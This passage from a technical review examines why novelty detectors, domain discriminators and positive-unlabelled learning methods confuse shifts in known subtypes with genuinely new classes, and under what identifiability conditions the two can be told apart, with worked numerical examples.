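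More recent detectors have the same problem. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at the highest severity to both known and novel images. The network had trained on ImageNet, and the novel images came from five other collections. The AUROC of a simple confidence score fell from 0.87 on clean images to 0.73 on corrupted ones. The AUROC of ViM, which combines features with the classifier's outputs, fell from 0.88 to 0.30, and that of a Mahalanobis score from 0.81 to 0.26.

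An AUROC below 0.5 means that known images usually received higher novelty scores than novel ones. Most detectors that relied on stored information about the training features performed badly in this test. Lee and colleagues suggest that this information no longer matches the images once corruption changes their features. With another network trained on CIFAR-100, ViM's AUROC fell less, from 0.76 to 0.63, so the reversal does not always occur.

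Models with broader training did better, but they still got worse on corrupted images. Lee and colleagues also tested detectors built on CLIP, a network trained on a very large number of images paired with text. The AUROC of one of these detectors, LoCoOp, fell from 0.97 to 0.84. In all these tests, both known and novel images were corrupted, and AUROC measures only how they rank against each other. It does not measure how many corrupted known images would exceed a threshold chosen on clean data.

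*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes full-spectrum detection, a benchmark closer to the problem here. A detector must accept both ordinary and shifted images of known classes while flagging new classes. The paper notes that the shifted images make the task harder because they confuse the model.

There is also evidence that detectors miss milder shifts. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) aimed to detect shifted images of known classes and found standard source-only detectors ineffective. This insensitivity helps in novelty detection, because a detector that hardly reacts to a shift will raise few extra false alarms because of it.

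These image studies support the claim that familiar classes can receive high novelty scores when they look unusual, but none of them changes only the proportions of subtypes while keeping each subtype's appearance fixed. If some subtypes are flagged more often than others, a mix with more of those subtypes will produce more false alarms; this is arithmetic and needs no experiment. An operator would still have to find out how much the flag rates differ, which requires some way to tell the subtypes apart.

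### When a domain discriminator learns the shift

A domain discriminator compares the target data with the source data directly, so an input that is equally rare in both should not get a higher score for being rare. But the discriminator learns any difference between the two datasets, and a novel class is only one possible difference.

Suppose bookshops fall from 90% to 10% of the known photographs while bakeries rise from 10% to 90%, and mountains make up 5% of the target data. The last column below shows how common each kind of photograph is in the target relative to the source.

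| | Share of source | Share of target | Target-to-source ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshops | 90% | 9.5% | 0.11 |
| Bakeries | 10% | 85.5% | 8.55 |
| Mountains | 0% | 5% | Infinite |

Chaudhari and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the discriminator's score approaches the logarithm of this ratio, the target density divided by the source density. If support overlap and separability hold, the ratio is infinite for novel inputs and finite for known ones. The discriminator then ranks every mountain above every bakery, and some threshold separates them perfectly.

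A classifier that tells source from target normally assigns each input to the collection more likely to have produced it. If the collections are equally large, this natural threshold is a ratio of 1, and bakeries are well above it. The detector therefore flags all the bakeries along with all the mountains, which gives it a false alarm rate of 90% on the known target photographs and a precision of 5.5%. This can happen even with a subtype that was already common and easy to recognise. One that rose from 50% to 90% would have a ratio of 1.71, which is also above the threshold.

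A source-only detector produces fewer false alarms when its high-scoring subtypes become less common. A discriminator, by contrast, raises a subtype's score when that subtype's share grows. Since a fall in one subtype's share means a rise in another's, a large enough shift in either direction can cause false alarms.

Setting a much higher threshold would work if the scores were exact. The ratios correspond to a probability of 89.5% that a given bakery photograph came from the target data, against 100% for a mountain. With limited data, the model has to estimate these probabilities, and the gap can disappear in small regions of the feature space. Suppose each collection has 1,000 photographs, so the source has 100 bakeries and the target has 855. A small region with ten target bakeries should also contain about 1.2 source bakeries, but by chance about 31% of such regions contain no source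 bakeries. A flexible model can then learn that these regions occur only in the target, just like the regions that contain mountains. With ten times as much data, the same region would hold about 100 target bakeries, and the chance that it held no source bakeries would be below one in 100,000.

A model with little flexibility may also be able to learn only one of the differences between source and target. Suppose it can mark only one group as "target" and calls everything else "source". If it marks nothing, it misclassifies all the target photographs, which are half of the pooled data. Marking the mountains reduces the error from 50% to 47.5%. Marking the bakeries reduces it to 12.25%, even though that misclassifies the bakeries in the source data. Training therefore favors marking the bakeries, which reduces the error about 15 times as much because they make up 85.5% of the target data and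 the mountains only 5%.

Wald and Saria illustrate this with a two-dimensional plot. The known data form two clusters whose proportions change between source and target, and the novel data form a third group. A linear discriminator trained by logistic regression mainly separates the two known clusters, so it labels one of them as novel, and the true novelties are not the points farthest from its boundary. A different straight line would have separated the novel group, but the training objective led the model to pick up the change in proportions instead.

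In the same plot, the discriminator separates source from target better than a true novelty detector does at most thresholds. The novelty detector does better only when almost no source data is allowed to exceed the threshold. In the example with the shops, a perfect mountain detector flags 5% of the target and none of the source. A detector that also flags the bakeries flags 90.5% of the target but also 10% of the source. The second detector therefore scores better on an objective that counts all errors equally.

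Wald and Saria doubt that clustering the data first would recover the right subgroups in most complex datasets. They also doubt that training a larger model is a reliable solution, because a novel class is itself a small subgroup of the target data. Chaudhari and colleagues analyze such models mathematically and prove that, under certain conditions, a discriminator can rank novel inputs worse than chance.

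### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

Domain discriminators belong to the wider field of learning from positive and unlabelled data, or PU learning. In novelty detection, the source data are the positives, so "positive" means familiar, and the target data are the unlabelled data.

Discriminators have a good record in PU learning because the field usually assumes that the known data have not changed. If the mix of shops stays the same and 5% of the target photographs show mountains, the target-to-source ratio is 0.95 for both bookshops and bakeries, so separating the two subtypes doesn't help the discriminator tell target from source. The mountains are the only systematic difference, and even a fairly simple model will tend to find them.

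A method called uPU, for "unbiased PU", goes a step further and estimates the detector's true error on the target data without any labelled novelties. Gabetni and colleagues set out the derivation. Counting each wrong decision as one error, the quantity to estimate is

error = (1 − α) × share of known target inputs flagged + α × share of novel inputs missed

Nobody can observe the share of novel inputs missed. But the target inputs that the detector leaves unflagged consist of known inputs and missed novelties:

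share of target unflagged = (1 − α) × share of known target inputs unflagged + α × share of novel inputs missed

Rearranging the second equation gives the missing term. If the known data have not changed, the source data can take the place of the known target inputs, which gives

uPU error = (1 − α) × share of source flagged + share of target unflagged − (1 − α) × share of source unflagged

Every quantity here is observable except α, which someone has to supply or estimate. Training replaces the error count with a smooth loss, so that small changes in the model produce small changes in the estimate.

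Because of the subtraction, the estimate can fall below zero, which is impossible for a real error. This can happen even without a shift, when a flexible network overfits. A later version called nnPU ("non-negative PU") prevents this. The last two terms together represent the missed novelties, so nnPU replaces their sum with zero whenever it is negative.

Under background shift, the source data can no longer stand in for the known target inputs. The table compares the consequences for three possible detectors by applying the formulas to the photographs in which the share of bakeries rises from 10% to 90%.

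| What the detector flags | True error | uPU, with α = 5% | nnPU, with α = 5% | nnPU, with α = 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5% | 5% | 89% |
| Only mountains | 0% | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| Mountains and bakeries | 85.5% | −66.5% | 9.5% | 1% |

uPU gives its lowest error estimate to the worst detector. That detector leaves 90% of the source photographs unflagged but few of the target photographs, because most bookshops are missing from the target. The subtraction therefore gives an estimated error of −66.5%. In this example, nnPU corrects the ranking when α is correct, estimating an error of 9.5% for the bad detector and ranking the mountain detector best. Its correction was meant to limit overfitting, so this protection against shift is a side effect.

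The last column shows why the protection is fragile. One way to estimate α is to find the inputs with the lowest target-to-source ratio. If the known data are unchanged, that ratio equals 1 − α, since these inputs have become less common only because novel inputs take up part of the target. Under the shift, the lowest ratio is 0.11, for the bookshops, so the estimate of α becomes 89% instead of 5%, as if nearly all the bakeries were novel. With that value, the detector that flags them also scores better under nnPU. Wald and Saria observe that most methods for estimating α assume that the known data stay the same, so their estimates are unreliable under background shift.

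Gabetni and colleagues use this sensitivity to shift on purpose. They treat ordinary images as positives and try to find shifted images of the same classes in the unlabelled mixture. They found standard PU methods unstable because shifted and ordinary images overlap a great deal, so they developed a PU method that labels the unlabelled images in stages, starting with the clearest cases. It performed almost as well as detectors trained with full labels. If the aim had been to find new classes, every shifted image it found would have been a false alarm, and its output would not have shown that the image belonged to a known class.

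How much this hurts detection in practice depends on the shift. Wald and Saria tested a domain discriminator on the MIMIC-III patient records and the Tabula Muris cells, with novel inputs making up between 0.5% and 6% of the data. They drew the proportions of the known subgroups at random rather than choosing them to make the discriminator fail. On average, its AUROC was 94% of the best method's on the patient records and 95% on the cells, but its AUPRC was only about 80% of the best method's on both. The discriminator still ranked most novel inputs above most known ones, but it put more known inputs than the best method did near the top of its list, where people would look first.

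These are averages over 15 repetitions on the patient records and 8 on the cells, and the results varied between repetitions, especially for AUPRC on the cells. Wald and Saria also compared the methods without background shift, on the patient records and on artificial data. Their own method, which was the best in most of the shifted tests, no longer improved on the discriminator. The discriminator's losses are therefore more likely due to the shift than to a general weakness in its design.

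## When a novel class can be told from a shift

With unlimited data, a domain discriminator can rank every example of a novel class, such as mountains, above every example of a known class, such as bakeries, but only if support overlap and separability hold. Without some assumption of this kind, no method can guarantee that it will tell a novel class from a shift, however good its model.

### Why every method needs an assumption

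Wald and Saria prove this by swapping the roles of two groups. Suppose half of a hospital's new patients have symptom pattern Q and the other half have pattern D, and neither pattern appears in its old records. In one possible world, Q is a familiar illness in a kind of patient the hospital had never treated, and D is a new disease. In another, the roles are reversed.

The old and new records are the same in both worlds, so an algorithm given only the records will behave identically in both. But the correct answer for every new patient is reversed. If the algorithm misclassifies 10% of them in one world, it misclassifies 90% in the other. Its error averages 50% across the two, so in at least one world it does no better than random guessing.

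In each world, either "flag D" or "flag Q" makes no mistakes. A more flexible model wouldn't help, because the data are not enough to determine which rule is correct.

The proof sets the novel share α at one half, but the problem remains even if α is known to be small. Suppose the target contains 20 equally common kinds of input, all absent from the source, and the operator knows that exactly one is novel. Any of the 20 could be the novel one, and the data would be identical in each case. A detector that flags one kind finds the novel class in only one of these 20 cases.

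The same obstacle appears in a related problem with no novel class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concerns classifiers that output a set of possible labels, which should contain the true label at a chosen rate for every class. It proves that labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs don't determine how the model's scores are distributed within each target class, unless an assumption restricts how labels depend on inputs in the target.

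### Conditions that suffice under label shift

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. The novel share can fail this test even when the known classes have not changed. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. Applied to a target with 95% indoor photographs and 5% mountains, the proof shows that the data exactly fit the absurd claim that only 47.5% of the target belongs to known classes and the other 52.5% is a "novel class" made up mostly of indoor scenes with a few mountains.

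Garg and colleagues look for conditions that rule out such alternatives under label shift. Write the target as

p_target(x) = π₁p₁(x) + … + π_k p_k(x) + α p_novel(x)

Here p_j(x) is the distribution of inputs in known class j, and π_j is that class's share of the target. Under label shift, each p_j is the same in the source and the target, so the labelled source data determine it. If the shares π_j are identifiable, then the novel class's share and distribution are too, because subtracting the known classes from the target leaves the novel class.

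Their first sufficient condition is strong positivity. There must be a set of inputs X_sp such that

p_novel(X_sp) = 0, and the matrix [p_j(x)], with x in X_sp and j = 1, …, k, is diagonal and has full rank

In words, each known class must have some signature input that neither the other known classes nor the novel class ever produce. Suppose 10% of shopping photographs show a cash register and 20% of workplace photographs show a cubicle, and nothing else shows either. If 4% of the target photographs show cash registers, shopping places make up 40% of the target. If 11% show cubicles, workplaces make up 55%. The remaining 5% must be novel. The general formula is

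π_j = the smallest value of p_target(x) / p_j(x)

taken over the inputs that class j can produce. The ratio is smallest at the signature inputs because elsewhere other classes may add to the numerator. The novel class may look like a shop in other respects, as long as it never includes a cash register or a cubicle.

Separability is the other sufficient condition. It requires a set X_sep such that

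p_novel(X_sep) = 0, p_source(X_sep) = 1, and the matrix [p_j(x)], with x in X_sep, has full column rank

Under separability, the novel class never produces an input from the region that contains all the source data. The known classes may overlap with one another, provided that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. Neither separability nor strong positivity implies the other, because strong positivity allows the novel class to overlap with the known ones and separability does not require signature inputs.

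A weaker requirement, which Garg and colleagues call weak positivity, is that the known classes' distributions are linearly independent in some region free of the novel class. They show that this is necessary when every class occurs in the target, but it is not sufficient. In their example with two known classes, the same data fit a novel share of either 40% or 31%. Each solution has its own region free of the novel class, and the data don't show which region is the real one.

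Liu and colleagues object that separability conditions are hard to enforce in practice and that normal distributions don't satisfy them, since their tails never reach zero. They instead assume that the logarithm of the ratio between any two classes' densities, including the novel class's, is a linear function of chosen features, such as those computed by a pretrained network. Their model allows classes to overlap and still makes α identifiable under mild conditions. But the linear form is itself a restriction, and the model also assumes that the contents of each known class don't change. That assumption fails if bakeries replace bookshops inside the class of shopping places. The method that Garg and colleagues build on their own conditions relies on the same assumption.

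### Two worlds with the same data

Chaudhari and colleagues prove that strong positivity is no longer sufficient once the contents of a class can change. Their proof uses four possible inputs, called states. For example, suppose a photograph can show only shelves, desks, whiteboards or display cases.

In the source, 90% of shopping photographs show shelves and 10% show display cases, while 90% of workplace photographs show desks and 10% show whiteboards. The proof works for a range of such proportions. With these, it makes shopping places 89% of the source. After deployment, half of the photographs show whiteboards and half show display cases. There are two explanations:

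| State | What the photograph shows | Share of source | Share of target | If museums arrived | If classrooms arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shelves | 80% | 0% | – | – |
| 2 | Desks | 10% | 0% | – | – |
| 3 | Whiteboards | 1.1% | 50% | Known | Novel |
| 4 | Display cases | 8.9% | 50% | Novel | Known |

If museums are the novel class, the photographs of display cases show museums and those of whiteboards show known classes. If classrooms are the novel class, the whiteboards are in classrooms and the display cases belong to known classes. An algorithm receives the same data either way. If it flags only the display cases as novel, it makes no errors when museums are the novel class but is wrong about every photograph when classrooms are. Flagging everything or nothing gives an error of 50% in both scenarios.

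A domain discriminator would score whiteboards higher than display cases, because whiteboards have become 45 times as common and display cases only 5.6 times. This ranking would be correct for classrooms but reversed for museums.

Strong positivity holds in both worlds, because shelves are a signature of shopping places, desks are a signature of workplaces, and the novel class produces neither. But no target photograph shows shelves or desks, so the formula for the class shares puts both known classes at 0% and the novel class at 100%, when the true novel share is 50%. The disappearance of shelves would prove that shops had disappeared under label shift, but under background shift the shops may just look different.

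Support overlap also holds in both worlds, since whiteboards and display cases both occurred in the source. The problem is unsolvable because the novel class lies inside the source's support, the set of inputs the source can produce. Museums send pictures just like those that shops sent before.

As printed, the assumption that Chaudhari and colleagues call separability requires support overlap and a classifier that detects novelties without error, with all errors measured on target data. Their own two worlds meet these requirements. The assumption should therefore be read as also requiring the classifier to separate the novel class from everything in the source, including kinds of input that have since disappeared from the target. Wald and Saria state this requirement explicitly.

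### What restores the guarantee

Two conditions are enough when the data are unlimited:

- Every kind of known input in the target also occurs in the source.
- The novel class produces no input that the source can produce.

The correct rule is then to flag any input that occurs in the target but never in the source. The first condition keeps this rule from flagging known inputs, and the second ensures that it flags novel ones. The proportions of the subtypes don't matter, so bakeries can rise from 10% to 90% of the known data without causing a false alarm.

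Wald and Saria show in their supplement that the novel share, α, is also identifiable. It equals the share of the target that falls outside the source's support. If the second condition fails and part of the novel class looks like old data, this calculation still gives a lower limit on α. In the example with museums and classrooms, that limit is zero, which is correct but gives no information about α.

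Source-only detectors need stronger conditions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, assume that the known data do not shift and that the novel class never overlaps with them. They prove that these assumptions are not enough to guarantee detection, because a finite training set is compatible with infinitely many possible locations for the novel class. A guarantee becomes possible if a minimum distance separates known from novel inputs, or if the density of either varies smoothly. Even then, the amount of data needed can be fixed in advance only if the known inputs occupy a region of limited size.

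An adaptive detector at least has data on where the novel inputs fall. But with a finite sample, it can wrongly flag a very rare known subtype as a novel class even when support overlap holds.

### The scarcity-of-unicorns assumption

To state their limit on rare subtypes precisely, Wald and Saria call a group of inputs rare if it makes up at most a fraction β of the source. They measure how much such groups grow with the divergence

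d_(H,β)(source‖known) = the largest value of 2 × |P_source(g = 1) − P_known(g = 1)|, over classifiers g in H with P_source(g = 1) ≤ β

H is the set of classifiers that the training method can produce, and g = 1 means that g flags the input. To find the divergence, one would search H for a classifier that flags at most a fraction β of the source inputs but as many of the known target inputs as possible. If β is 1% and the best such classifier flags 0.5% of the source inputs and 3% of the known target inputs, the divergence is 2 × (3% − 0.5%), or 0.05. The scarcity-of-unicorns assumption is that the divergence is at most some value ε_shift < 1.

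Support overlap is the special case where β is zero. Groups absent from the source are then also absent from the known target inputs, so the divergence is zero too. For any β above zero, overlap alone sets no useful limit on the divergence.

The assumption is more demanding than it first appears because it covers any rare group that a classifier in H can pick out, whether or not the group has a name. Bakeries that rise from 10% of the source to 90% of the known target data were never rare, but a flexible classifier might pick out a tenth of them. That tenth rises from 1% to 9%, which gives a divergence of at least 0.16. A smaller β or a less flexible set of classifiers reduces the problem.

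### The error bound, term by term

The bound starts from an exact identity. Counting each wrong decision as one error,

error on target = α − share of target flagged + 2(1 − α) × share of known target inputs flagged

For instance, if 2% of the target photographs are mountains and 98% are indoor scenes, a detector that flags all of the mountains and 5% of the indoor scenes flags 6.9% of the target. The identity gives 2% − 6.9% + 9.8% = 4.9%, which is 5% of the 98% indoor share.

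Nobody can observe the last term on unlabelled data. The source supplies a substitute, since the flag rate on known target inputs is at most the flag rate on the source plus half the divergence. This gives

error on target ≤ α − share of target flagged + (1 − α) × (2 × share of source flagged + divergence)

where β in the divergence is the detector's own flag rate on the source. The main paper prints its version of this inequality without the 2 in front of the source flag rate. The proof in Wald and Saria's supplement includes a 2, and the inequality can fail without it.

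The inequality suggests a rule: flag as much of the target as possible while flagging at most a fraction β of the source. This is the basis of the paper's algorithm. Wald and Saria's Theorem 4.3 says that, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, a detector chosen by this rule satisfies

error ≤ error* + 4ε_shift + 2(β − β*) + R_source + R_target + √(2 ln(1/δ)) × (1/√n_source + 1/√n_target)

- The term error* is the target error of the best detector in H. It is zero if that detector is perfect.
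- The cost of the shift is 4ε_shift. More data does not reduce it unless β also shrinks.
- The ideal detector flags a fraction β* of the source, so 2(β − β*) is the cost of setting the cap higher than necessary.
- R_source and R_target are Rademacher complexities, which measure how well the classifiers in H could fit random labels on samples of the given sizes. They are large for flexible models and usually shrink as data accumulate.
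- The last term allows for unlucky samples, where n_source and n_target are the numbers of inputs and δ sets the tolerated risk of failure.

The theorem also requires the cap β to be at least β* + R_source/2 + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n_source)). The cap must exceed zero even when a perfect detector exists and β* is zero, because the proof allows for a gap between the flag rate measured on a sample and the true rate. But a higher cap admits more groups that may have grown, which can raise ε_shift. A team has to balance this requirement against the rise in ε_shift, which it can't measure.

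The guarantee is useful for a rare class only when there is a lot of data. Suppose both collections have 10,000 inputs, δ is 1%, a perfect detector exists, and the shift and complexity terms are zero. The last term is still 6.1 percentage points. The lowest permitted cap is 1.5%, which adds 3 points, so the theorem guarantees only that the error is below about 9%. If 2% of the target is novel, a detector that flags nothing has an error of just 2%. The bound would drop below 2% only with more than 200,000 inputs in each collection.

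A rule can perform much better in practice than its worst-case bound. Still, the theorem is better evidence that the rule is sound in principle than that it will work on a particular dataset. Chaudhari and colleagues add that the analysis doesn't apply to models large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly, which people usually prefer.

### When a rare subtype takes over

Suppose pharmacies make up 0.5% of the source photographs and 90% of the known target photographs, and 5% of the target photographs show mountains. Support overlap holds, and a sample of 10,000 source photographs should contain about 50 pharmacies.

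If β is 1% and a classifier can pick out pharmacies, the scarcity-of-unicorns assumption fails by a wide margin. The divergence is then at least 2 × 89.5%, or 1.79, while ε_shift must be below 1. The failure reflects a real ambiguity, because a truly new class could produce the same counts as the pharmacies if 50 of its pictures had slipped into the source under wrong labels. Wald and Saria allow a nonzero β partly for cases in which a new group of patients overlaps slightly with old data, so a 0.5% presence in the source does not prove that a class is familiar.

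A lower cap reduces the damage. The table assumes that the detector flags every mountain and fills the rest of the cap with pharmacies, and that it can flag any fraction of the pharmacies.

| Cap on source flags | Pharmacies flagged | False alarms as share of target | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 85.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 17.1% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 1.7% | 75% |

But 0.01% of 10,000 photographs is one photograph, too few to enforce the cap reliably. At this sample size, frequencies alone will not distinguish a novel class from a shift. Someone might be able to tell them apart by looking at the 50 source photographs and confirming that they show shops.

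### Whether anyone can check the conditions

Support overlap is an assumption about the target examples that belong to known classes, which nobody can isolate without labels. If a kind of input appears in the target but not in the source, it may be the novel class, or it may belong to a known class and violate the assumption.

Wald and Saria suggest an indirect check of the scarcity-of-unicorns assumption. A hospital could obtain records from a second hospital where it believes no new group has emerged, then train a classifier to flag as many of the second hospital's patients as possible while flagging at most a fraction β of its own. Twice the difference between the two flag rates estimates the divergence between the hospitals. The estimate is useful only if the later shift is no larger than the difference between the hospitals. That might be a reasonable assumption for gradual change, but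 it would be risky in a pandemic.

For label shift, Garg and colleagues note that one can check identifiability when there are finitely many possible inputs and their distributions are known exactly. The check tries every candidate for the region free of the novel class and counts how many give a valid solution. In an example with four inputs and two known classes, only one of the six candidate pairs does. The time required grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the result is theoretical and the check is impractical for photographs. The check also assumes that the shift is a label shift.

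Chaudhari and colleagues test separability with an oracle, a classifier trained on the true labels to distinguish novel from known inputs. They regard an AUROC and an AUPRC above 0.98 as ideal. The Amazon reviews fall short, so experiments on them test what happens when separability holds only roughly. In a similar check by Wald and Saria, the oracle was nearly perfect on the Tabula Muris cells but not on the MIMIC-III patient records. They attribute the weaker result to doctors' use of diagnostic information that the model doesn't have.

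Passing the test doesn't prove that the novel class and the source never overlap. If 7% of the data were novel and 2% of the novel inputs were indistinguishable from known ones, an otherwise perfect oracle would still have an AUROC of about 0.99 and an AUPRC of about 0.98. A low score may be due to overlap, but it may also be because the oracle had too few examples or poor features.

The larger difficulty is that the test needs labelled examples of the novel class. Researchers have them because they simulate novelty by withholding a known class, but an operator waiting for an unknown class has none. The operator can withhold each known class in turn and check whether an oracle separates it from the rest. A failure would show that the features are too poor to distinguish classes of that kind. Even if the oracle separates every known class, the class that eventually arrives may be harder to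 separate.

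## Reweighting and aligning old and new data

Domain discriminators work well when the known data have not changed, so several methods first try to undo the background shift. Reweighting methods give source examples more weight if their class has become more common in the new data, as with bakeries, and less if it has become rarer, as with bookshops. Alignment methods change the features a model computes so that they are similar for old and new inputs of the same class.

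### How PULSE corrects class proportions

Garg and colleagues designed PULSE for label shift with one new class. It has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the known classes in the source data.
2. Estimate each known class's share of the target. For shopping places, PULSE looks for a range of high classifier scores that almost nothing but shops reaches. If 60% of the source's shopping photographs reach it, and 11.4% of all target photographs do, shopping places make up 0.114 / 0.6 = 19% of the target.
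3. Rescale the shares to add up to one and resample the source to match. If workplaces make up 76% of the target, the resampled source has 20% shopping places and 80% workplaces.
4. Train a discriminator to tell the resampled source from the target. In each round, PULSE estimates α and leaves out the fraction 1 − α of target inputs that look most familiar, so that the discriminator does not learn to call them novel.
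5. Combine the discriminator with the classifier from step 1, adjusted to the new class shares.

A simpler method treats each known class as a separate problem of learning from positive and unlabelled data, then calls an input novel if every class's classifier rejects it. Garg and colleagues found that the errors of these classifiers accumulate. On CIFAR-100, which has many classes, the method caught 99% of the novel images but classified only 23% of the known ones correctly.

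The table gives accuracy over all classes, with the error in the estimated novel share in brackets. BODA is an alignment method described below.

| Method | CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 images | Tabula Muris cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| BODA | 63% (16 points) | 36% (41 points) | 77% (8 points) |
| Domain discriminator | 47% (33 points) | 46% (5 points) | 73% (7 points) |
| One problem per class | 84% (4 points) | 36% (30 points) | 86% (31 points) |
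| PULSE | 86% (1 point) | 63% (8 points) | 88% (6 points) |

PULSE had the highest accuracy on all seven datasets in the paper, although the plain discriminator estimated the novel share better on CIFAR-100. These are good results, but Garg and colleagues created the shifts by changing class proportions, so the method's main assumption held. Novel classes also made up a large share of the target data, 22% to 64% in the main tests. Step 2 needs a range of scores that is nearly pure for each class, and Garg and colleagues note that the method can fail without one.

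### What PULSE leaves unchanged inside a class

Suppose shopping places and workplaces each make up half of the known photographs before and after deployment. Among the shopping places, bakeries rise from 10% to 90% and bookshops fall from 90% to 10%. Mountains make up 5% of the target.

If PULSE estimates the class shares perfectly, it finds no change and leaves the source as it was:

| | Resampled source | Target | Target-to-source ratio |
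|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 50% | 47.5% | 0.95 |
| Bookshops | 45% | 4.75% | 0.11 |
| Bakeries | 5% | 42.75% | 8.55 |
| Mountains | 0% | 5% | Infinite |

Correcting this shift would require a weight of 9 for each bakery and 1/9 for each bookshop. PULSE applies a single weight to all shopping places, so its discriminator still receives a large excess of bakeries.

Step 2 can also fail. Suppose only bookshops get the classifier's highest confidence scores for "shopping", and two thirds of bookshops get them. Then 60% of the source's shopping photographs score that high, but only 3.2% of all target photographs do. PULSE would estimate that shopping places make up 5.3% of the target instead of 47.5%. After rescaling, it would resample the source to 10% shopping places and 90% workplaces. Bakeries would then make up 1% of the source, and their ratio would rise from 8.55 to about 43, so the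 correction would make the known data look less alike than before.

A better classifier for "shopping" would not help, because PULSE would still lack the subtype labels it needs to weight bakeries and bookshops separately.

### Propensity weighting

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) allows a different weight for every example. One motivating case is medical records, which list only diagnosed diseases. People with severe symptoms are more likely to see a doctor, so the diagnosed patients are a biased sample of the sick.

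Their propensity score, e(x), is the probability that a positive example with features x has a label. In novelty detection, that is the probability that a known input comes from the source. Suppose the known inputs are photographs of shops. The source has 900 bookshops and 100 bakeries, and the target has 95 bookshops, 855 bakeries and 50 mountains. Of the 955 bakeries, 100 are in the source, so e(x) for a bakery is about 0.105.

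Each source bakery therefore stands for 1/e = 9.55 bakeries, itself and 8.55 in the target. Training starts by counting every target photograph as novel. It then counts each source bakery as 9.55 known examples and subtracts 8.55 examples from the novel side. This removes 100 × 8.55 = 855 bakeries, all of those in the target. The bookshops cancel in the same way, so only the 50 mountains still count as novel.

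Bekker and colleagues prove that this correction is unbiased when the scores are exact. If the estimate ê is wrong, each known example contributes an error proportional to

1 − e/ê

If the estimate for bakeries is double the true value, the subtraction removes only about 380 of them. The other 480 or so stay on the novel side, where they outnumber the mountains by almost ten to one. Underestimates can do more damage, because the error grows without limit as ê approaches zero.

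Estimating e requires further assumptions. Bekker and colleagues assume that e depends on only some of the features, and they alternate between fitting e and fitting the classifier. This could work if an engineer knew that the shift depended only on, say, the city where someone took the photograph. *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* (Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2022) shows that without such restrictions, infinitely many propensity scores fit the same data. One of them is e = 1 for every known input, which would mean that the target contained no known inputs.

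Gerych and colleagues prove that e becomes identifiable if the features determine without ambiguity whether an input is positive. In that case, for known inputs,

e(x) = the probability that an input with features x comes from the source

A domain discriminator estimates the same quantity. The formula gives zero for novel inputs, so knowing the exact value for every input would be enough to identify the novel class without the weighting. In practice, the weighting may still help by combining imperfect estimates across many examples, but the discriminator's errors carry over into the weights.

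Their second set of assumptions lets the classes overlap, but requires that positives resembling negatives be less likely to have labels. Wald and Saria reject this kind of assumption for novelty detection. A subtype can be rare in the source for reasons unrelated to whether it resembles the novel class, and a group that is new to one hospital might be common at another. When they tested propensity weighting under a shift in hidden subgroups, it ranked novel patients somewhat more precisely than a discriminator did, but novel cells much less precisely.

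### Why the ratios are hard to estimate

*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves that the propensity score is proportional to the density of labelled examples divided by the density of all positives, so estimating the score means estimating a density ratio. With photographs or documents, no input occurs twice, so a method must use nearby examples to estimate how common each kind of input is.

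The number of features makes this hard. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, represented each CIFAR-10 image by 1,024 numbers and each newsgroup document by 9,216. Imagine that the features are independent and normally distributed, and that deployment moves the average of each by a tenth of a standard deviation. Nobody would notice so small a change in one feature. But the usefulness of n weighted examples falls to roughly that of

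n × exp(−0.01 × number of features)

unweighted ones. With 10 features, 10,000 examples are still worth about 9,000. With 100 features they are worth about 3,700, and with 1,024 they are worth less than one, because a handful of examples carry nearly all the weight. This happens even when the ratios are exactly right.

A change only in subtypes is much less severe. With weights of 9 for the bakeries and 1/9 for the bookshops, 10,000 source photographs of shops have an effective sample size of about 1,200. But although only two weights are needed, a general density-ratio method searches all 1,024 features for differences and will find some by chance.

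A flexible classifier can also separate the two collections almost perfectly by memorising them. *PUe* (2026) describes this failure in the method of Bekker and colleagues, where the estimates can approach 1 for labelled examples and 0 for unlabelled ones. A score of 1 means that each source bakery represents only itself, so nothing is subtracted and all the target bakeries count as novel. *PUe* rescales the weights to control them, but that cannot restore information missing from the scores. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid the problem by adjusting the classifier's threshold instead of estimating propensities.

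### Weighted conformal tests

Density ratios can also correct the threshold of a detector without retraining it. A conformal test compares a new input's novelty score with the scores of source examples that the detector did not train on. The result is a p-value, which is small if few source examples score as high. Under background shift, the source examples no longer represent the known inputs, so Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, weight them. Apart from the treatment of ties, the formula is

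p = (w_new + weight of source examples scoring at least as high) / (w_new + weight of all source examples)

Each weight w is the density of known target inputs divided by the density of source inputs, and w_new is the weight of the input under test.

Suppose the source contains 900 bookshops and 100 bakeries, and only ten of them, all bakeries, score higher than a new bakery. Without weights, p is 11/1,001, or 1.1%, so a test at the 5% level flags the new bakery. If each bakery has a weight of 9 and each bookshop a weight of 1/9, the ten bakeries count as 90 and the whole source as 1,000. Adding the new bakery's own weight of 9 to both makes p 99/1,009, or 9.8%, so the test accepts it as familiar.

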